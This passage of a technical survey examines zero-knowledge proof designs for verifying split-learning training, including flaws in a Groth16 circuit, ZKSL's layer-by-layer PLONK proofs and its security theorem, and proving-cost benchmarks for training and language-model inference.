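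$$2^{\eta} W'_{ij} = R^{u}_{ij} + 2^{\eta} z_{W'} + \left\lfloor 2^{\eta}\left(\frac{s_W}{s_{W'}}(W_{ij} - z_W) + \frac{s_{U'}}{s_{W'}}(U'_{ij} - z_{U'})\right)\right\rfloor.$$

Here $\eta$ is at least 22, so the circuit multiplies the scale ratios by about four million or more before rounding. The matrix $R^u$ holds the rounding error and, like any remainder, needs a range check, $0 \le R^{u}_{ij} < 2^{\eta}$.

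Suppose the range checks are in place. The equation still rules out almost nothing. Take a single node, so that $K$ is one number, and set it to $-0.5$, the negative of the learning rate in the two-unit layer from the earlier sections. That layer started with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -2 & 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

where $W'$ is the result of honest training. The witness is then

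$$U = \frac{W' - W}{K} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 6 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is the true gradient. But the same formula produces a witness for any other $W'$. A server that skips its update has $W' = W$ and proves it with $U = 0$. A server that wants the second row of its weights to be $(-3, 1)$, the row that gave the forged gradient $(-6, 2)$ in the earlier example, puts $(8, 6)$ in the second row of $U$. The proof passes in both cases, because the equation asks only for some $U$ that accounts for the change, and one always exists as long as $K$ is not zero.

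A limit on the size of the entries in $U$ would cap how far the weights can move in one round. The server could still move them in any direction and repeat the step in the next round.

The equation also fails to hide $U$. The verifier knows $W'$, $W$ and $K$, so it can do the same subtraction and division to obtain the gradient up to rounding. With several nodes, $K$ is a row of coefficients and $U$ has one row per node, so the verifier learns only the weighted sum of the rows. This improves privacy somewhat but not soundness, because a dishonest server can put the whole change it wants into one row and fill the others with zeros.

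Worse for the client, the equation includes neither the cut activations nor the returned gradient $g_z$, so the proof passes verification no matter what gradient the server sends. The circuit as printed therefore cannot support the claim that the proofs stop injected activations and gradients.

### Equations from a data marketplace

The same two-part circuit appears in *martFL* (2023), which Alaa and colleagues cite, and it makes sense there. *martFL* describes a marketplace in which a buyer pays many data providers for updates to a shared model. $U$ holds the providers' updates, and $K$ holds the weight the buyer gives each update, which also determines each provider's pay. The providers commit to their updates before the buyer evaluates them. The buyer must then prove that the new model equals the old one plus the weighted sum of the updates, so that it cannot use one provider's work and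 credit another.

In this setting, the only computation in dispute is the sum. *martFL* states that it does not prove the end-to-end training process. In split learning, the dispute is about where $U$ came from, which a correct sum does not resolve.

Before the sum, the marketplace circuit also computes a commitment $cm = \mathsf{Commit}(U, r)$ with a random number $r$, so that the verifier can check the proof against a fixed but hidden $U$. The 2025 paper does not list this step among its equations, but the implementation that Alaa and colleagues tested may include it, or other constraints that they left out of the text. A commitment to $U$ alone would not be enough, because the server could commit to the row $(8, 6)$ as easily as to $(6, 2)$.

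What the circuit lacks is the forward and backward relations, which would tie $U$ to the client's batch, as Zheng and colleagues require.

The weights should also move from the public inputs into the witness, with public commitments to them. As printed, the statement reveals the complete server partition to the verifier in every round. It also slows verification, because a Groth16 verifier's work grows with the number of public inputs. ResNet-18, the experiment's network, has about 11 million weights, nearly all on the server, so making both the old and new weights public would require some 22 million public inputs per batch.

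### The experiment

Alaa and colleagues tested their design on CIFAR-10. Each client ran the first part of ResNet-18, and a simulated server ran the deeper convolutional blocks and the classifier. They shuffled the 50,000 training images, divided them equally among the clients, and used a batch size of 32. They ran tests with 1 to 1,000 clients and with circuits of 500, 700 or 1,000 variables.

These circuits are very small for this task. The first layer of ResNet-18 has 64 output channels. Even if the network then shrinks each channel to 8 by 8 values, as the most compact common version does, one image produces 4,096 activations at the cut and a batch produces 131,072. A circuit with 1,000 variables could not hold a quarter of one image's activations, let alone the layers that process them. The 512-unit layer in the previous section needed almost 295,000 constraints just to check its forward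 matrix product for a batch of the same size.

Random sampling could in principle justify a small circuit. In *martFL*, the buyer publishes the whole new model, and then a random draw outside the buyer's control selects a fixed number of parameters to prove. This works because each entry of a weighted sum depends only on the matching entries of the updates. But a gradient entry depends on the activations and weights of many layers, so proving a sample of 1,000 entries would still involve most of the network.

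The experiment measured time, and the 1,000-variable circuit was consistently slower than the smaller ones. Training without proofs was always fastest. With more clients, each batch took longer, as did generating and verifying the proofs. But the measured time for a full pass through the data fell as the number of clients grew from 1 to 100, as one would expect when the data is divided among them. A single client has 1,563 batches, while each of 100 clients has 16, so the total number of batches hardly changes.

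The paper is inconsistent about the estimated time per pass. It describes the estimate as almost constant when discussing scalability, but as rising with the number of clients when comparing the proofs with a blockchain.

Two features of the set-up make the scaling results hard to interpret. First, the clients were threads sharing a single GPU and CPU, so part of the slowdown per batch comes from competition for hardware, which clients with their own machines would not face. Second, runs with up to 15 clients used a workstation with 32 GB of memory, while larger runs used FinisTerrae III, a supercomputer in Galicia. Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that this change affected the results and therefore discuss relative instead of absolute times, but a ratio between runs with 10 and 100 clients still compares two different machines. The safest comparison is between circuit sizes at the same number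 of clients.

The experiment did not include a cheating party. Adding a server that returns a false gradient would test whether the verifying entity rejects it.

### Comparison with a blockchain log

Alaa and colleagues compared their design with one that has no proofs and instead sends activations and gradients through a blockchain, a ledger that records every exchange and that many machines keep jointly so that no single machine can rewrite it. The blockchain design's batch time stayed nearly the same as the number of clients grew. The researchers conclude that zk-SNARKs are slower than lightweight blockchains but can verify the computation, which blockchains cannot.

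The first half of the conclusion is true of a log. In the two-unit layer, the correct gradient was $(2, 8)$. If the server sends $(4, 7)$, the ledger permanently records $(4, 7)$. The server cannot later deny sending it, and an auditor with access to the server's weights could recompute the round and expose the error. But by then the client has already updated its layers with the false gradient.

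Several of the same researchers had built a fuller system of this kind, *HLF-FSL*, a few months earlier (Beis-Penedo, Díaz-Redondo and colleagues, 2025). It uses Hyperledger Fabric, a blockchain whose members are known organisations, to coordinate split learning with many clients at once. The activations and gradients travel outside the permanent ledger, which keeps only hashes and references. The server fetches the activations, computes the gradients and updates its own weights off the chain. Beis-Penedo and colleagues report the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 and MNIST as with a central coordinator, and say the blockchain adds little time.

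Their system does check one computation, the averaging of the clients' copies of the client layers after a round. Each client downloads the others' weights, computes the average itself and posts a hash of the result, and the clients then agree on a common hash. A client that computed a different average would post a different hash. This check depends on several parties doing the same small calculation, so it can't cover the gradients from the server partition, which only one party runs.

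Ledgers and proofs are also less separate than the experiment suggests, because a blockchain can verify proofs. In *martFL*, the buyer deposits money with a program on the Ethereum blockchain, which runs the Groth16 check. If the proof fails, the deposit goes to the providers. In tests, each function of the program took less than 0.1 seconds and cost less than a quarter of a US cent. Those figures depend on proving only a fixed number of sampled parameters. In split learning, the activations and gradients of a whole batch would be public inputs, and the program would have to process all of them or a hash of them.

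## Layer-by-layer proofs in ZKSL

Zheng and colleagues presented ZKSL at the security conference NDSS in February 2026. It centres on the forward and backward relations missing from the Groth16 circuit. Both sides of the cut use PLONK to prove their forward pass, gradients and weight updates.

In the paper's example, a tax office, a bank and an insurer each have some data on the same loan applicants, and a lender knows which applicants defaulted. Each data holder runs its own first layers and sends the results to the lender, which concatenates or adds them and runs the remaining layers. Zheng and colleagues call the data holders (the clients) "passive parties" and the lender (the server) the "active party".

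Because the server holds the labels, the clients cannot run SplitGuard or Gradients Scrutinizer. The server wants the model for itself, and the clients do most of the computing in the image networks the researchers tested. In their VGG11, the client's layers take 57 million arithmetic operations, compared with 11 million for the server's. Neither side trusts the other, so both have to prove their work.

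### One round of the protocol

1. Each client commits to its batch and its weights, computes its cut activations, and proves that they follow from the committed values. It sends the activations, the commitments and the proof.
2. The server checks every client's proof and rejects the round if one fails. Otherwise it joins the activations, finishes the forward pass, computes the loss from its labels and derives the gradients.
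3. The server updates its weights, commits to the new ones and proves all of this work. It sends out the proof, the new commitment and the gradient for each client.
4. Each client checks the server's proof, updates its own layers, commits to the result and proves the update to the server.

ZKSL's layer-by-layer proofs cover the three relations on the server's side, and the clients must meet the same standard. However, the published algorithm omits some links the proofs need.

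The server's proof refers to commitments to the loss and the weights, but the algorithm lists no commitment to the labels. In the toy network $\hat{y} = w_s z$ with $w_s = 3$ and $z = 1$, the correct gradient is $3(3 - y)$. With the true label 1 it is 6, but a server that can choose the label can set $y = -7$ and produce a valid proof of a gradient of 30. Class labels limit this manipulation, though a server could still mislabel chosen examples. Zheng and colleagues assume that every party commits to its data before training, so the server's proof could be fixed by making it refer to that commitment. The clients' batches need the same fix, because each client makes a new commitment to every batch and no step in the algorithm ties the batch to the data the client committed to at the start.

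The other link concerns the clients' activations. A client checks the server's proof against a commitment to the joined activations of all clients, which the client cannot open without seeing what the others sent. If nothing else ties the client's own activations to the proof, the server could ignore them and run its layers on something else, much as it could when replaying an old proof. Under the stated requirements, the joined activations must come from the clients' proven ones. The circuit could enforce this by taking each client's activations under a separate commitment that the client checks itself.

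### One proof per layer

A single circuit for a deep partition is very large, and the prover has to work through it as one job. ZKSL divides the job by layer. The server runs its layers in the ordinary way and records the values between them, $z_0, z_1, \dots, z_n$, where $z_0$ is the joined activations. It commits to each $z_k$ and to each layer's weights $\theta_k$. For each layer $L_k$ it then proves

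$$z_k = L_k(z_{k-1}; \theta_k)$$

for the values inside the commitments $C_{z_{k-1}}$, $C_{\theta_k}$ and $C_{z_k}$. No proof needs the result of another, so separate threads can make them at the same time. At the end, the prover combines them into one proof.

The commitments link the proofs of consecutive layers. The two-unit layer from the earlier sections turned $(3, 1)$ into $(0, 7)$. Suppose a second layer follows and the server proves that layer correctly, but starting from $(5, 7)$. Both proofs are valid, but the first refers to a commitment to $(0, 7)$ and the second to a commitment to $(5, 7)$. The verifier rejects because the two commitments should match and don't, and it learns neither pair of numbers.

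Zheng and colleagues write out the scheme for the forward pass only. In the backward pass, each layer's proof must refer to the same commitments $C_{z_k}$, so that both passes use the same intermediate values.

A chain of layers weakens the guarantee slightly, as a long chain of rounds does. *NanoZK*, which proves language-model inference layer by layer in a similar way, includes a theorem that the chance that a false result passes verification is at most the sum of the chances for the individual layers, plus a small term for the commitments. For 32 layers at the usual security level, this bound is about $3 \times 10^{-37}$.

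The speedup depends on the hardware. On one 32-core processor, proving by layer cut the time for a training round from 25.3 to 11.9 seconds for LeNet, a small image network, but only from 246.9 to 213.7 seconds for VGG11. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the limited parallel capacity of a single machine, which is plausible because a prover working on one big circuit already uses many cores. Similarly, in the *NanoZK* experiments, using one worker for each part of a 12-layer model made proving only 2.66 times as fast on a single processor, because the workers competed for its memory cache. Even with more machines, the total time can't be shorter than the time needed to prove the slowest layer.

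### A column for the committed values

Hashing the new weights inside the circuit in every round would take many rows of the PLONK table, even with Poseidon, a hash function designed for circuits.

But PLONK's prover already commits to each column of the table, and in the version ZKSL uses, each commitment is one point on an elliptic curve, however long the column. Zheng and colleagues put the private values in separate columns and use the commitments to those columns as the public values. They call this PC-PLONK, for "privacy commitment".

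For the two-unit layer, the weight column would hold 2, −1, 1, 4 and the biases −6 and 0. The row that computes $2 \times 3 = 6$ has its own cell for the 2, and a copy constraint forces that cell to equal the first entry of the weight column. If the server writes 5 in the cell, the copy constraint fails. If it also changes the column, the commitment no longer matches the published one. The security argument for PC-PLONK is that, to use a false weight, the server must either break PLONK's copy-constraint mechanism or find a second column with the same commitment.

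The circuit barely grows, because each use of a weight adds only a copy constraint. Zheng and colleagues did not measure the saving because they considered a version with hashing inside the circuit infeasible at their scale. The best evidence comes from inference tests by Lycklama and colleagues. Hashing the weights with Poseidon multiplied the prover's time by 3.3 to 17.1, while their two methods, which copy the weights into extra columns, raised it by 1% to 15% with the same kind of commitment.

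Column commitments can be compared between layers only if the output of one layer and the input of the next sit in the same order, each in a column that contains nothing else, and both provers use the same random blinding values. The two tables also need the same number of rows, because the commitment depends on the polynomial that runs through the column, and that polynomial changes with the length of the table. A narrow layer next to a wide one would have to be padded, or the server would have to prove separately that the two commitments hold the same values.

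Lycklama and colleagues describe a leak that can occur when many proofs are made against one commitment, and it could occur here too. Each PLONK proof reveals the value of the column's polynomial at a random point, and after enough proofs these values would determine the whole column. Blinding values hide only a fixed number of these points. The owner of a finished model does not know how many proofs it will make, but a ZKSL prover does, because each round's weights are used in only a few proofs before they are replaced. Adding a few more blinding values should therefore prevent the leak, but Zheng and colleagues do not discuss this.

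### Embedding tables

Banks and insurers mostly hold categorical data, such as job type or region, rather than images. A network handles these with an embedding table, which has a row of numbers for each category. The client looks up the row and sends it. The lookup is trivial on a computer, but the usual method in a circuit writes the category as a list of zeros with a single 1 and multiplies that list by the whole table. With 20,000 categories, 9 numbers per row and a batch of 64, this takes 11.5 million multiplications, nearly all of them by zero.

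A lookup argument can show directly that a row is in the table, but the work grows with the length of the row. ZKSL first compresses each row $E_i$ to one number, $v_i = E_i \cdot r$, where $r$ is a random vector, and then looks up only the pair $(i, v_i)$. Take three rows, $(1, 2)$, $(4, 0)$ and $(3, 5)$, in the small field with 101 elements, and let $r = (10, 7)$. The compressed table is then

$$(1, 24), \quad (2, 40), \quad (3, 65).$$

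A client that claims $(3, 5)$ for category 3 gets $30 + 35 = 65$, which is in the table. If it claims $(2, 5)$, it gets 55 and the lookup fails.

As with Freivalds' check, a false row has a negligible probability of passing by chance, but a client that knows $r$ too early can construct one that passes. For example, the row $(-4, 15)$ also gives 65. To prevent this, $r$ must depend on commitments to the table and to the claimed rows.

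Compressing the 20,000-row table takes 180,000 multiplications once per batch, and each lookup adds very little. In the tests, the usual method took 4.5 seconds for a batch of 4 and 38.9 seconds for a batch of 64. The new method took about 2.5 seconds for both.

### The security theorem

Zheng and colleagues define security as a game. Every party publishes a commitment to its data, and training starts. An attacker may take over any of the parties at any time, the server included, and learns all their secrets. The parties it controls send whatever it likes, while the others follow the protocol. The attacker wins if one of these things happens:

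- The checks accept a message that the agreed computation could not have produced from any data matching the sender's commitment.
- The checks accept an update that is not the gradient of the agreed loss on any such data.
- An auditor who later goes through the public log accepts a record that contains either fault.

The theorem bounds the attacker's chance of winning by

$$n\,T\,Q\,(\varepsilon_{\text{PLONK}} + \varepsilon_{\text{Com}}) + \delta.$$

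Here $n$ is the number of parties, $T$ the number of rounds and $Q$ the number of proofs and other items each party submits per round. The two $\varepsilon$ terms are the chances of breaking PLONK and the commitment scheme, and $\delta$ is a negligible error from the proof technique. With two parties, 30,000 rounds and 16 items each, the factor in front is 960,000, or about $2^{20}$, so the run has about 20 bits less security than a single proof. This is consistent with the estimate of a 25-bit loss for runs of millions of steps.

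The guarantee starts from the committed data. Zheng and colleagues leave checking whether those data are true to audits or other controls outside the protocol. A bank that invents salaries before committing to them, or a lender that falsifies its labels, can still honestly prove every later step. Zheng and colleagues also exclude inference attacks, in which a party works out private data from messages it is entitled to receive. This exclusion matters a lot for embedding tables, because two customers in the same job category get the same row, so a server that receives the rows can tell which customers share a category without breaking the protocol.

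Under the definition, a message is valid if the agreed computation could have produced it with some choice of randomness. The sender does not have to show that it sampled that randomness honestly, so the definition permits the dropout cheat described earlier, in which the server picks the units to switch off. A server could switch off all 512 units of a layer in every round and still meet the definition, although with a dropout probability of one half the chance of that selection in any one round is $2^{-512}$. It would be more useful to an attacker to try thousands of selections in each round and send the gradient that best serves its purpose.

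The choice of batch is unconstrained in the same way. The computation in the definition takes a party's whole data set as input, so the selection of examples has to count as part of the randomness. A client could therefore train on the same ten favourable records in every round and still pass verification.

Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) describe earlier proofs of training as starting from the data and a random seed. ZKSL could do the same with few changes to its proofs by deriving the dropout selections inside the circuit from a seed the client helps choose. In a network without dropout, the only random choice left is the batch.

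The definition is also loose about the data, since it requires only "some data matching the commitment". A commitment is much shorter than the data behind it, so a great many data sets share each commitment, and binding means only that nobody can find two of them. Taken literally, almost any activations that the client's layers can produce, including invented ones, could therefore meet the definition. A verifier needs proof that the sender knows such data, which is knowledge soundness. A SNARK provides this, so the protocol probably satisfies the stricter definition too, but the theorem as written does not include it.

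### How long the proofs take

The researchers built ZKSL in Rust, on an existing PLONK library called Halo2, and compared it with Kaizen, the system of Abbaszadeh and colleagues for proving ordinary training. On the 32-core processor with 256 GB of memory, the proofs for one training step of the whole network took this many seconds:

| | Kaizen | ZKSL, one circuit per stage | ZKSL, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
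| LeNet | 123.9 | 25.3 | 11.9 |
| AlexNet | 213.2 | 131.6 | 98.1 |
| VGG11 | 386.5 | 246.9 | 213.7 |

The LeNet figures are for a batch of two images. The paper gives no batch size for the other two networks. Both are much smaller than the original networks they are named after. This AlexNet has about 0.5 million weights, compared with roughly 60 million in the original.

ZKSL's speed advantage over Kaizen on LeNet shrinks as the batch grows. ZKSL is about ten times as fast with a batch of two images, but with eight it takes 49.1 seconds to Kaizen's 183.7. The 73% saving in the paper's abstract comes from the eight-image result. The same sentence of the abstract gives an accuracy of 99.4%, but that figure comes from a different experiment, on the loan-default model DeepFM. The paper reports no accuracy figures for the three image networks.

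In a second experiment, the client held the convolutional layers (only five of the eight in VGG11), and the server held the rest. The next table gives the proving time per round in seconds, on the processor and on a machine with eight RTX 4090 graphics cards.

| | LeNet, CPU | LeNet, CPU by layer | LeNet, GPUs by layer | VGG11, CPU | VGG11, CPU by layer | VGG11, GPUs by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
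| Client, forward | 8.26 | 2.66 | 0.50 | 63.54 | 23.06 | 2.86 |
| Client, backward | 8.61 | 3.91 | 0.46 | 64.67 | 40.58 | 4.22 |
| Server, forward | 3.72 | 2.35 | 0.53 | 61.65 | 11.74 | 1.48 |
| Server, loss gradient | 2.13 | 2.06 | 0.40 | 3.72 | 3.73 | 0.83 |
| Server, backward | 7.18 | 2.89 | 0.55 | 62.54 | 22.14 | 1.49 |
| Total | 29.90 | 13.87 | 2.44 | 256.12 | 101.25 | 10.88 |

Proving VGG11 layer by layer takes 101 seconds in this experiment and 213.7 seconds in the earlier comparison. Zheng and colleagues do not explain the difference. For LeNet, the two totals are close.

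Verification took 5 to 7 milliseconds on either side for all three networks, so a client can check the server in less time than its own training step takes. Proving took much longer. In the VGG11 test, the server spent about 128 seconds on a CPU proving 0.175 seconds of computation, roughly 730 times as long, when the proof was not divided by layer. With eight GPUs and one proof per layer, proving took 22 times as long as the computation.

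Even 730 probably understates the gap, because the baseline is much slower than well-tuned training code would be. If the batch was two images and a training step takes three times the work of a forward pass, the server did about 66 million operations in those 0.175 seconds, while an ordinary processor can do billions per second.

Clients also have a lot of proving to do. In the VGG11 test, the client needed 7.1 seconds of proving per round on the graphics cards, compared with 3.8 for the server. A hospital that chose split learning because it had just one graphics card could not do this proving, but it can leave out its own proofs if it only wants to check the server.

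At two images per batch, one pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images takes 30,000 rounds, or about 20 hours of proving at 2.44 seconds per round. This assumes that the LeNet figures in the table are for batches of two, which the processor times suggest, and that the eight cards make all the proofs one after another. It ignores computing and communication. Zheng and colleagues also timed complete rounds without overlap at 2.75 seconds each, which would bring the total to 23 hours. Asynchronous scheduling shortens the pass by starting the next round while the last one's proofs are still running. If only the server proves its work, the estimate is about 12 hours. Without any proofs, the same pass would take some 17 minutes of computing, even with their slow baseline.

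Larger batches would not help much. On the processor, ZKSL took about 6 seconds per image whether the batch held two images or eight.

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) get the same time per round in *OPFL*. They extrapolated the published ZKSL figures to 5,000 LeNet steps and got 12,190 seconds, against an estimated 1,920 seconds for a method in which several machines jointly repeat the training on encrypted shares of the data. They did not run ZKSL, and they caution that the measurements come from different hardware. Their workload also uses one image per step, while the ZKSL figures are probably for two, so the joint method may be closer to three times faster than six. Unlike a proof, the joint method gives a result that is only as trustworthy as the machines that take part.

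## The cost of proving and of checking

For the small networks in ZKSL, the server takes seconds or minutes to prove a computation that it runs in a fraction of a second, and the client checks the proof in a few milliseconds. Proving time and checking time grow with different quantities, so the balance between them can be quite different for a larger network.

### A cost model for one round

Let $P$ be the number of weights in the server partition, $B$ the batch size, and $A$ the number of activations that the server's layers produce for one example. In the 512-unit layer used earlier, $P = 262{,}144$, $A = 512$ and $B = 32$. Freivalds' check for its three matrix products takes $3P + 6BA$ multiplications, and the server also has to rescale $P + 2BA$ results. Other layers have other coefficients, but the prover's work keeps roughly the same form:

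$$N \approx a\,P + b\,BA.$$

The first term does not depend on the batch size. It accounts for 89% of the multiplications in the 512-unit layer, so doubling the batch adds only 11%. Convolutions gain less from large batches. The convolution in the earlier example has 36,864 weights and 16,384 activations per image, so $BA$ exceeds $P$ once the batch has three images.

Proving time grows in proportion to $N$ with sum-check and as $N \log N$ with Groth16 or PLONK. The client's time is

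$$T_{\text{check}} \approx v(N) + c\,X,$$

where $X$ is the number of values in the messages, which are public inputs, and $v(N)$ is the time to check the proof itself, which is constant in Groth16 and grows slowly in sum-check systems.

| Cost | Grows with | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Proving time | $P$ and $BA$ | server |
| Prover memory | the largest piece proved at once | server |
| Commitment to new weights | $P$, in every round | server |
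| Sending the proof | nothing (Groth16), or slowly with $N$ | both |
| Checking | $X$, and slowly with $N$ in some systems | client |

A client that must also prove its own layers pays the server's kind of cost on top.

Measurements on language models are consistent with this. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a prover for fine-tuning by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains only small matrices added to its layers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports timings of this prover for one training step of a 7-billion-parameter model on an 80 GB A100 graphics card, with inputs of different lengths, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

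| Input | Proving | Checking | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 38.0 s | 11.6 s | 13.6 GB |
| 512 tokens | 76.1 s | 17.7 s | 18.5 GB |
| 2,048 tokens | 253 s | 39.7 s | 39.9 GB |

Opening the commitments to the frozen weights, which ties the proof to those weights, took about 11.5 seconds at every input length. Opening the commitments to activations and other intermediate values took 6.2 seconds at 64 tokens and 54.6 seconds at 2,048. A short input spreads the fixed time over fewer tokens, so proving takes about five times as long per token at 64 tokens as at 2,048. Each additional token adds more proving time as the input grows, about 0.085 seconds between 64 and 512 tokens and 0.115 seconds between 512 and 2,048, probably because attention compares each token with the others and $A$ itself grows.

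A proof can fail for lack of memory. With a 13-billion-parameter model and 2,048 tokens, the same prover's memory use peaked at 56.2 GB, which is too much for a 40 GB card. On the 80 GB card, the proof took 327 seconds. Moving data between devices, by contrast, took at most 8% of the proving time in Xia and colleagues' measurements.

### Kaizen, the 2024 starting point

Kaizen, by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, showed what resources a proof of training for a deep network requires. Its prover handles each training step with GKR, a chain of sum-checks. The prover starts from a claim about the last layer's values, reduces it to a claim about the layer before, and continues until only claims about the inputs and weights remain. It settles those by opening commitments to the inputs and weights, so most intermediate values don't need to be committed.

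A separate proof for every step would give the verifier thousands of proofs to check, so Kaizen adds recursion. The prover writes the verifier's checks as a circuit. Along with each new step, it proves that the proof of all earlier steps would have passed these checks, so the latest proof covers the whole run. Commitment openings are awkward to check inside a circuit, so Abbaszadeh and colleagues built a commitment scheme that lets the prover merge many such checks.

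The prover needs 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an image network with 10 million weights, at a batch size of 16. The proof is 1.63 MB and takes 130 milliseconds to check, regardless of how many steps came before. Compared with general-purpose recursion, the prover is 24 times as fast and has 27 times less memory overhead. Even so, one pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would take 3,125 steps, or about 33 days of proving.

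The shorter time for Kaizen in the ZKSL comparison, 386.5 seconds per step, is for a much smaller network that is also called VGG11.

### What the proof-system families cost on neural networks

General-purpose SNARKs take at least a thousand times as long as the training they prove, according to Garg and colleagues. Most also keep every intermediate value in memory, and for this reason Garg and colleagues call Groth16 completely infeasible for training. Their own protocol, which avoids elliptic curves, proves the training of a logistic regression (a single-layer model) on 262,144 records with 1,024 features. Ordinary training takes about 1 second, and the same training takes 11.5 seconds in the 128-bit field that the proof needs, before any cryptography. The proof takes another 518 seconds, plus 3,690 seconds for data checks that the prover could reuse for other models.

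Within the sum-check family, the commitment scheme mostly determines what the client has to download and check. Xia and colleagues proved the same transformer block (one attention layer and the layers around it) on a CPU with three schemes:

| Commitment | Proving | Checking | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyrax (elliptic curves) | 13.5 s | 5.8 s | 0.94 MB |
| KZG (elliptic curves, as in PLONK) | 14.2 s | 6.1 s | 0.88 MB |
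| Orion (hashes) | 9.3 s | 2.4 s | 6.25 MB |

The hash-based version also uses a 31-bit prime, while the others use a 254-bit prime, so the commitment scheme is not the only cause of the difference. Split learning already sends megabytes in each round, so the larger proof is worth accepting for the shorter proving and checking times.

*ZKTorch* (2025) makes the opposite trade-off. It builds proofs from small KZG blocks and merges them. On a single server, it proved every model in a standard set of inference benchmarks for small devices. When Xia and colleagues ran it on part of a transformer block, the proof was only 14.9 KB and took 0.07 seconds to check, but making it took 400 seconds and 48 GB of memory. These figures can't be compared directly with those in the table, which are for a full block, but they show the general pattern that a pairing-based system puts a light load on the client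 and a heavy one on the server.

### Proofs of inference in 2025 and 2026

Early proofs for language models already ran on one machine. zkLLM, a sum-check system from 2024, proves a 2,048-token pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in 803 seconds on an A100, with a proof under 200 KB. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, proves a pass through the much smaller GPT-2 in 21.8 seconds on a CPU server, apparently for 32 tokens.

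Two systems from November 2026 are much faster: Sable, Solberg's prover, and FlashProve, which Anthropic built with several collaborators. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes FlashProve's test on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The table compares both systems with DeepProve, a sum-check system that Xia and colleagues timed on a small model.

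| | DeepProve | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 270 million | 32 billion | 400 billion, about 17 billion active per token |
| Tokens in one proof | 512 | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Hardware | 24 CPU threads | one RTX PRO 6000 | one H100 |
| Proving | 1,615 s | 92.5 s | 58.8 s |
| Host memory | 146 GB | up to 188 GB | about 290 GB |
| Proof | 16.7 MB | 141 MB | 18.8 MB |
| Checking | 3.8 s | 19 s on one core | 21 s on one core |

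Each column uses a batch of one sequence. An older system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model as FlashProve, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). That is nearly 900 times as long as FlashProve took.

DeepProve's developers report 64 tokens per minute for the setting in the table, and Xia and colleagues got 57 on their own machine. Both rates exclude the time the prover takes to run the quantized model and record its values, which was two-thirds of the total. Including that time lowers the rate to about 19 tokens per minute.

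FlashProve's headline rate of 110 tokens per second comes from proving 24 requests together, which takes about 220 seconds. A single request takes 58.8 seconds, or about 17 tokens per second. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) quotes the single-request figure, which is the relevant one for a client waiting for a gradient.

The overhead ratios are also hard to compare. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time. Sable's baseline is Solberg's own integer engine, while FlashProve's is vLLM, a widely used serving program, on eight cards. A faster baseline raises the ratio for the same prover. FlashProve's proofs are also zero-knowledge, unlike Sable's.

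Solberg's comparison with zkLLM is sounder. Sable takes 40 to 64 times less time than zkLLM per parameter and token. Part of that speedup comes from a newer card, and Sable's proof is several hundred times larger, but neither would change the order of magnitude of the server's time savings.

All of these proofs cover the forward pass only.

### Why training rounds cost so much more

A training round adds matrix products and range checks that multiply the work of inference by a modest factor. The larger difference is that training keeps changing the weights, so the server cannot spread the work of committing to them over many proofs.

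FlashProve's prover takes 39 minutes to commit to the model once, and that commitment then serves about 16 million requests, which comes to 0.15 milliseconds per request. If every round changed all the weights, the server would have to commit again each time, and 10,000 rounds would need 271 days for commitments alone. Zheng and colleagues give the need for fresh commitments in every step as one reason why proving training in a single circuit is impractical.

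LoRA keeps the large commitment fixed, because only the small added matrices change. In Liao and colleagues' tests on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, the one-time commitment takes 156 to 554 seconds and each step takes 122 to 249 seconds. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports faster steps, at 16.8 seconds and 23.6 GB for 2,048 tokens, or 31.2 seconds and 37.9 GB when the added matrices are twice as large. Its tests ran on machines with two to four 80 GB cards and, according to Xia and colleagues, it does not report the size of the model, so it is unclear how much of the speedup comes from the method.

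At these speeds, proving 10,000 steps takes 47 hours with the faster system and about 29 days at the 253 seconds per step that Xia and colleagues measured. Systems that prove training in which every weight changes handle far smaller networks. The largest such network that Xia and colleagues list has 11.2 million parameters. Its prover, for training with added noise to protect privacy, runs on one CPU core and takes up to 8.5 seconds per example.

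The server can also batch fewer proofs during training. FlashProve can collect 24 unrelated requests and prove them together in less than a sixth of the time they would take separately. In training, a client's next batch of activations depends on the gradient from the current round, so the server cannot collect 24 rounds from one client unless that client uses gradients before receiving their proofs.

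### Hardware, sparsity and aggregation

Faster hardware has helped mainly where researchers designed the whole prover around it. Sable keeps the values in a 31-bit field that suits a GPU's integer units, and it recomputes intermediate values instead of storing them all. Speeding up one operation helps less, because the others then take most of the time. Chimera runs the sum-check part nearly 8 times as fast on a GPU, but the complete proof only 1.27 to 1.64 times as fast. Xia and colleagues made four engineering changes to zkLLM, but the gains and losses cancelled out, and it took 29.0 seconds instead of 29.1.

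Chip designs could bring much larger speedups, such as the 801-fold speedup over a CPU for zkSpeed, a design by Daftardar and colleagues. But only three of the 20 accelerator designs that Xia and colleagues reviewed were tested on a neural network, and all three used convolutional networks. The speedups may not carry over to language models, where lookups and intermediate values take up much of the proving time.

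Sparsity reduces $N$. By removing weights and shrinking lookup tables, Maheri and colleagues cut the prover's memory by 67% and its time by 46%, and lost about one percentage point of accuracy. These figures come from the abstract, but the paper's introduction swaps them, giving 46% for memory and 67% for time. Frozen layers could benefit in the same way, but a server that updates all its weights would have to agree in advance which ones are zero and keep them at zero for the whole run.

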